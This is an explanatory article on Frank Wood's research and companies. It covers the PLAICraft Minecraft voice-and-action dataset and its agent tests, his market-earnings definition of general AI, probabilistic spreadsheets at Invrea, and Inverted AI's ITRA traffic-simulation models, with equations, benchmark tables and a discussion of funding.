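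Volunteers play through a web browser, and the game runs on a rented Amazon computer with the same software for everyone. The computer records the screen, the sound the player hears, the player's microphone, the keyboard and the mouse. Players can talk to others who are nearby in the game, and nobody sets them tasks. They share one lasting world, so a base that ten people built over a year is still there when they return.

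The timing has to be exact because people often react to each other within a fraction of a second. If the streams were out of step, a model could learn that an effect comes before its cause. The team aligns all the streams to the start of the video file. An add-on inside the game logs the mouse and keyboard to the millisecond, up to 100 times a second, and a separate system log serves as a check. For training, the original version compresses the video to 10 frames a second and the sound to 75. Since one video frame matches 7.5 sound frames, the data come in blocks of 200 milliseconds, each with two video frames and 15 sound frames. The team also removes movements that no player made. For example, Minecraft moves the cursor back to the middle of the window whenever the inventory opens or closes, which looks like a sudden hand movement in the raw data.

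The 2025 version reported over 10,000 hours from more than 10,000 people, with 200 hours open to the public. A 2026 revision raised the totals to over 13,300 hours and 18,117 people. The median participant recorded only one session of about four minutes, so the team released only the recordings of people with at least five hours of play. The release contains 5,525 hours from 232 players, about 42% of the hours but 1.3% of the participants, so a model trained on it learns mostly from enthusiasts.

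The dataset includes 48 test prompts, taken from sessions in which one person asks another to do or say something. In one, a person asks for the key that ends the word "STOP", and in another, how many hearts of damage an arrow has done. Wood and his colleagues knew of no public Minecraft agent that could both listen and speak, so they gave four open agents the instructions as text and used only the ten prompts that called for a key the agents could press. Each agent tried each prompt ten times. OpenHA pressed exactly the right key in 17 of its 100 attempts and JARVIS-VLA in one, while STEVE-1 and Open P2P never did. In most attempts the agents pressed nothing.

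These scores are probably somewhat harsh. The test counted only the 50 milliseconds in which the human had begun to respond, so an agent that would have pressed the key a moment later got no credit. Open P2P had not trained on Minecraft, and all the prompts came from three sessions by one player. The team tested only open agents, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest AI systems could do.

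The recording system would work with any desktop program. He and colleagues suggest using it to train agents that can operate a whole computer, and perhaps robots that people now control from a screen.

### Wood's views on general AI

Wood's interest in general AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of things people can, is much older than PLAICraft. On 24 July 2015 he gave a keynote on probabilistic programming at a Berlin conference on artificial general intelligence. AGI-15's *Schedule* also lists an impromptu tutorial he gave on Anglican that evening. The other speaker listed in AGI-15's *Keynotes* (2015) was Jürgen Schmidhuber, who talked about the revival of recurrent neural networks. Two years later, Wood wanted to combine the two approaches. In the abstract for his PLDI keynote, Wood (2017) wrote that linking deep learning with probabilistic programming was leading to powerful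 new AI techniques.

In the research statement in his 2022 CV, Wood still focused mainly on probabilistic programming. He hypothesized that more work on it would let researchers quickly build models for perception, reasoning and choosing actions that went beyond what people thought deep learning could do at the time, especially when learning from data with few or no human labels. So far, probabilistic programming does not seem to have produced such a leap. The largest advances since then have come from big neural networks, and his own group's work on video and images also depends on neural networks. His probabilistic approach has lasted better, since diffusion models also represent a range of possible answers and sample from it.

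In his 2022 interview with UBC Computer Science, Wood used "agent" to mean, roughly, a computer program that directs useful actions, such as steering a car. He proposed that an intelligent agent must be able to make money while posing as a human worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs such as marking which images contain stop lights. It must also keep making money as pay for tasks that machines can do falls to zero. He considered this definition arguably more refined than the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's.

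The test is demanding because the agent has to keep earning. Suppose labelling an image pays five cents and someone writes a program to do it. Others soon do the same, and the price falls to the cost of the computing, perhaps a tenth of a cent. A program that can only label images now earns nothing. To pass, an agent has to find work that still needs people, learn to do it, and move on again when other machines can do it too.

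This has advantages over a fixed exam. Developers can train a system for an exam until a high score means little, but in a market, work pays less once it becomes easy. The customers who judge the work are also spending their own money, though they may not check it carefully, so an agent could earn something by guessing.

The definition has a more serious problem if the agent succeeds, because software is easy to copy. If one agent can learn any online job, a million copies can too, and competition among them and with people pushes the price of every job towards the cost of computing. The first copy might make $50 a day while it is the only one, and the millionth might make nothing, although their abilities are identical. Earnings therefore depend on scarcity as well as ability, so very capable agents could fail the test because they had become common. The test could instead use what an agent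 would earn if it were the only one of its kind, but that amount would have to be estimated. The definition probably works best while people still do much of the paid work and capable agents are rare.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The index covers only finished projects, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can keep earning as prices fall.

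Wood's definition assumes falling pay, but the PLAICraft paper, which he co-wrote, treats the loss of work as a social risk, warning that agents could displace people who earn money in virtual economies. He and his colleagues also worry that players may mistake agents for people, and that companies could use convincing agents to manipulate players' emotions for profit, with younger users especially at risk. Their dataset raises a privacy problem, because voice recordings are hard to anonymize fully. They call for careful governance, openness and a say for the people affected, but do not propose specific rules.

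## Which companies came out of his research, and what do they make?

### Invrea and the probabilistic spreadsheet

Wood was a director of Invrea from January 2016 to January 2021, according to his University of British Columbia CV. The company's research applied probabilistic programming, his main subject at Oxford, to spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Probabilistic Programming* (Wu, Perov and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, starts from the observation that millions of people already write simulations in Excel, often without realising they are programming.

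A typical financial forecast has some cells for assumptions and others that calculate results from them. To allow for uncertainty, people type in different assumptions and see what changes. When real figures arrive, they type them over the forecast, but entering January's real sales doesn't correct the growth rate assumed for the rest of the year.

Wu and colleagues added two kinds of formula. An uncertain cell might contain =GAUSSIAN(2,10), which draws a random number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. An observed cell might contain =ACTUAL(4.72,"gaussian",B2,2), which means that the real value was 4.72 and that such values scatter around the prediction in cell B2 with a standard deviation of 2. These are Excel versions of the "sample" and "observe" instructions in Wood's earlier language, Anglican.

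One example fits a straight line to US GDP figures from 1950 to 1983. The model column calculates 4.72 + slope × (year − 1950), where the slope is the uncertain cell above, and each year has an ACTUAL cell. Before the data are added, the slope could be almost anything. With the data, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.099 and a standard deviation of 0.018. The standard deviation would be about 0.53 with only the first four years, so most of the precision comes from the later years.

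Excel itself runs the inference, through an add-in that applies much the same method as Anglican to thousands of copies of the sheet's values. This gave a mean slope of 0.098. The language bans circular references, so every calculation is sure to finish, which is not true of probabilistic programs in general. The method also works with functions whose inner workings are hidden, such as Excel's internal rate of return. Microsoft's Tabular, an earlier probabilistic language for Excel, could not handle such functions and ran its inference in separate software. Wu and colleagues admitted that their prototype was quite slow.

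Wood's CV lists two other companies without describing their business. He founded Betacular in August 2010 and directed it until April 2018, and he became a director of DeRisk in April 2022.

### Inverted AI and the need for traffic that reacts

Wood became a director of Inverted AI in November 2018, seven months after he joined UBC. Techcouver (2023) describes Adam Ścibior as Wood's co-founder, the company's technology chief and a UBC professor. Wood's CV lists Ścibior as his postdoctoral fellow from February 2019 to January 2022, paid partly by Inverted AI. It also lists a grant titled "Probabilistic Programming for Autonomous Driving" from Mitacs and the company, worth $240,000 a year from 2019 to 2021.

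Inverted AI's main product is simulated traffic. Developers of automated vehicles test their software in simulators, which need other road users for the test vehicle to interact with. The simplest source is a recording of real traffic, but recorded cars can't react. If the test vehicle brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind drives into it. Cars that follow hand-written rules do react, but Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation* that a standard set of rules doesn't capture the variety of human reactions. Inverted AI instead trains neural networks on recorded traffic and uses them to control the simulated drivers and pedestrians, called non-playable characters (NPCs).

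### Imagining the Road Ahead

The company's core model is ITRA, short for *Imagining The Road Ahead* (Ścibior, Lioutas and colleagues, 2021). It moves the whole scene forward a tenth of a second at a time. For each road user, it repeats the same steps:

1. Draw a picture of the surroundings from above, 256 by 256 pixels for an area 100 metres square, centred on that road user and turned to face the same way.
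2. Draw two random numbers, z, from a standard bell curve.
3. Feed the picture, z and a memory of earlier steps into a neural network, which outputs an acceleration α and a steering angle β.
4. Calculate the new position, direction and speed.

Everyone moves at once, and the program then draws new pictures, so each road user can respond to what the others have just done. The random numbers let the same scene unfold differently. For example, when a car circling a roundabout is near an exit, some numbers make it leave and others make it go round again, as real drivers do.

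The fourth step uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel:

v′ = v + α·Δt

x′ = x + v′·cos(ψ + β)·Δt

y′ = y + v′·sin(ψ + β)·Δt

ψ′ = ψ + (v′ / l)·sin(β)·Δt

Here v is the speed, x and y the position, ψ the direction the car faces, Δt the time step and l the distance from the car's centre to its rear axle. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with α at 1 metre per second squared, β at 0.03 radians and l at 1.5 metres. After a tenth of a second, it is travelling at 10.1 metres per second, has moved 1.01 metres and has turned about 1.2 degrees. These equations rule out impossible movements. When Ścibior and colleagues let the network choose each new position and direction freely, some cars drove sideways or spun.

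Training has to deal with the fact that a recording shows what a driver did but not the value of z that would have produced it. A second network therefore looks at the real action and proposes a distribution q over z. This resembles inference compilation, Wood's earlier method, except that the model of the world is now learned as well. Training maximises a sum over road users and time steps of

E_q[log p(s′ | b, z, h)] − KL(q ‖ p(z))

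where s′ is the recorded next state, b the picture and h the memory. The first term is larger when the prediction is close to what happened. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the bell curve. It matters because there is no real action to look at when the simulator runs, so z has to come from the bell curve alone.

The simulator is differentiable, so the computer can calculate how a small change in any network weight would alter every later position, including effects that pass through the pictures. The network can therefore learn from the delayed results of its own steering. To test whether this feedback was necessary, Ścibior and colleagues trained one version with blank pictures after the first second and another with pictures of where the real car had gone. Both made inaccurate predictions with almost no variety.

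They trained the model on INTERACTION, a collection of about 10 hours of traffic with 36,000 vehicles at 11 locations. Given one second of movement, it had to predict the next three seconds. The table shows errors in metres, counting only the best of six predictions.

| Method | Average error | Error after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ITRA | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| ReCoG | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| TNT | 0.21 | 0.67 |
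| MultiPath | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| DESIRE | 0.32 | 0.88 |

These were the best published results on the dataset at the time, and the paper won the best paper award at a 2021 workshop on autonomous driving. The comparison with ReCoG somewhat favours ITRA, because ReCoG makes the same prediction every time and so gained nothing from six attempts. Much of the data also came from a crowded Chinese highway, where prediction is easy. ITRA's final error was 0.36 metres there, compared with 0.77 metres at a German roundabout.

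A bigger problem for a simulator is that this score counts only the best of the six predictions, so the other five could be absurd without making it worse. Ścibior and colleagues reported that on unfamiliar road layouts the cars sometimes left the road for no sensible reason. The researchers also had no direct way to tell a car which exit to take.

### Giving the simulated drivers instructions

*Control-ITRA* (Lioutas, Ścibior and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems. The training data grew to more than 1,000 hours of drone recordings from 19 countries, and users could now give a car points to pass through, a target speed, or both. The program draws the next point as a circle on the car's picture. Aggressiveness is hard to define directly, so users can control it roughly through target speed.

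The collision rate depended heavily on how the team chose the target points for training. Each training example lasted four seconds, and a model trained with the car's final position as its target learned to arrive in exactly four seconds. So when the target was a point that the real driver had reached after eight seconds, the car rushed, and the collision rate was 29%. Training with points at random distances along the route cut it to 3%.

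Lioutas and colleagues then tried the model on five difficult scenarios in places it had not trained on. In traffic, giving it points to follow lowered its collision rate from 21% to 11% and the share of runs in which it left the road from 11% to 2%. Target speeds worked less well. The table gives results in traffic for 20-second runs.

| Target speed | Reached without instruction | Reached with instruction | Collisions without | Collisions with |
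|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 39.6% | 76.3% | 21% | 18% |
| 20 km/h | 68.0% | 72.6% | 23% | 23% |
| 35 km/h | 28.5% | 46.8% | 21% | 35% |
| 55 km/h | 4.0% | 21.8% | 22% | 40% |
| 90 km/h | 0.0% | 0.6% | 22% | 40% |

The paper concludes that the model can follow instructions in new places without more infractions, but this does not hold at the higher target speeds. Some extra collisions are to be expected, since a high target speed is meant to make a driver more aggressive. The cars rarely reached the higher speeds, partly because the test roads had a single lane and the runs were short. Lioutas and colleagues also blamed the training data, which contained few examples of fast driving.

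### Planning ahead without becoming slow

Wood's group has also built traffic simulators from diffusion models, the noise-removing networks used in its video work. These can plan all the movements in a scene together, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, identifies the amount of computation they need as their main challenge. If the test vehicle does something unexpected, the plan is out of date, and making a new one every tenth of a second is slow.

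As a compromise, Liu and colleagues' model keeps a plan in which the next moment is nearly free of noise and later moments are progressively noisier. At each step, it removes the remaining noise from the next moment, shifts the plan forward and adds a very noisy moment at the end. Most of the plan carries over, so each step needs less work, but enough noise remains for the plan to change.

They tested this in 1,440 recorded scenes by slowing one car so that it covered only half its original route. The model controlled everyone else and had to avoid that car for four seconds.

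| Method | Collision rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Plan once, never revise | 5.2% | 4 s |
| Make a new plan at every step | 1.4% | 41 s |
| Predict one step at a time | 1.6% | 41 s |
| Rolling plan, 5 steps ahead | 1.9% | 20 s |
| Rolling plan, 10 steps ahead | 2.4% | 12 s |

The shorter rolling plan halved the computing time but slightly increased collisions. The simulation still took five times as long as real time, on a graphics card that was already several years old.

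### What customers can buy

Inverted AI sells access to its models over the internet. The customer runs a simulator and controls the test vehicle, while the company's servers work out what everyone else does. SiliconANGLE's *Inverted AI secures $4M to simulate human drivers with generative AI* (2023) describes four services:

- Initialize places road users on a map with plausible positions and speeds, as if they were already driving. Without it, a simulation has to run for a while before the traffic looks natural.
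- Drive takes the current state of the scene and returns everyone's state a tenth of a second later.
- Scenario generates a complete scene, including pedestrians, buses and traffic lights.
- Blame works out who caused a collision.

Only Initialize and Drive were generally available at the end of 2023. The other two were in beta testing, according to the company's announcement, which CDO Magazine published. Blame takes as input the map, the movements of up to 100 road users before a crash, and which two of them collided. Inverted AI's *BLAME* documentation lists reasons and a confidence score as optional outputs. Developers who run thousands of simulations can use Blame to avoid studying every crash in which another driver was at fault.

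In May 2024, Inverted AI's *User Guide* listed the system's practical limits. The company had optimised it for runs of up to 20 seconds in an area about 300 metres across. Maps had to be flat and come from the company's own collection, and only vehicles were available. Customers could not rely on the system to run in real time, so the guide advised running several simulations in parallel. The guide also promised future controls over speed and choice of exit, and *Control-ITRA* demonstrated this kind of control the following January.

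### Is simulation the only answer?

In his 2022 interview with UBC Computer Science, Wood cited a study by RAND, a US research institute, and said that fully verifying each release of an automated vehicle's software requires 16 billion kilometres of driving. He concluded that simulation was clearly the only answer.

The distance needed depends on what a developer has to prove, and a rough calculation shows how it can reach 16 billion kilometres. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 150 million kilometres, which is close to the US rate. A vehicle with the same record would have about 107 fatal crashes in 16 billion kilometres. A count of that size varies by chance by about 20% either way, so this much driving would measure the fatality rate to within about 20%. A hundred cars averaging 40 km/h day and night would need more than 450 years to cover the distance.

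A weaker claim takes much less driving to prove. If the vehicle had no fatal crashes, 450 million kilometres would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers, and the same hundred cars could cover that distance in about 13 years. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so developers can measure those sooner still. The 16 billion figure therefore makes sense only if deaths are the measure, the rate has to be known fairly precisely, and evidence from earlier releases doesn't count.

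Wood is right that developers need simulation, because even 13 years is too long to wait for a software update. But simulated kilometres are only as informative as the simulated drivers are realistic, and the rarest behaviour is the hardest to learn from recordings. *Beyond Imitation Learning* (2026), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, argues that the most important situations on highways are the least likely to appear in records of human driving, and that models trained to imitate those records eventually stop improving. The paper is about the software that drives the truck, but the objection applies equally to simulated traffic. *Control-ITRA* has a mild form of the same problem, since its data contains few examples of fast driving. Torc instead trains its software by trial and error against copies of itself. This can produce many more rare situations, but the drivers in them may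 not behave like people.

The published evidence for Inverted AI's models comes mainly from comparing their predictions with recorded journeys and counting infractions on unfamiliar maps. Lioutas and colleagues also showed that their model closely reproduced the range of speeds in its training data. These tests provide good evidence about ordinary driving but little evidence about whether serious mistakes happen as often as they do in real life. Collisions occurred in about a fifth of 20-second runs, a far higher rate than for human drivers, even allowing for deliberately difficult scenarios. A developer could still use the simulated traffic to find faults or compare two versions of the same software, but would need much stronger evidence to use it to estimate how many people a vehicle would kill per billion kilometres.

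Developers can address the shortage of rare events by writing them in by hand. In November 2025, Foretellix, an Israeli company that makes testing software for automated vehicles, announced a joint product with Inverted AI (Foretellix, 2025). The developer specifies an event, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and Foretellix's software sets up the conditions for it. Inverted AI's models then control the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The developer can test a rare event many times with varied traffic, but still has to think of the event and estimate how often it happens.

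### Funding and changes of direction

In December 2023 Inverted AI raised US$4 million (about C$5.3 million) in a seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. The Canadian investment firm Yaletown Partners led the round, and other investors included Inovia Capital and Blue Titan Ventures, SiliconANGLE reported. The company planned to spend the money on research and products, especially ITRA. When the companies announced the Foretellix product, it was available to selected partners, and a wider release was due by the end of 2025.

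Simulated traffic does not seem to have been the company's main goal at first. In *Inverted AI*, an undated profile, the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab says the company would use probabilistic programming to build an agent that could control a vehicle at "level 4", meaning the car drives itself under certain conditions without a person ready to take over. By 2021 Ścibior and colleagues were describing ITRA as a better fit for simulated drivers than for real cars, because it copies people's bad habits as well as their good ones.

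Inverted AI has since returned to driving real vehicles, or perhaps never stopped. Texas Instruments' *Inverted AI Ltd*, an undated page for the chipmaker's partners, lists onboard vehicle planning and control software, validation software, and real and synthetic data. F4 Fund's *Inverted AI is focused on solving the infraction-free planning problem*, an undated investor's profile, also puts planning first and describes the drone recordings as a cheap way to collect data on behaviour.
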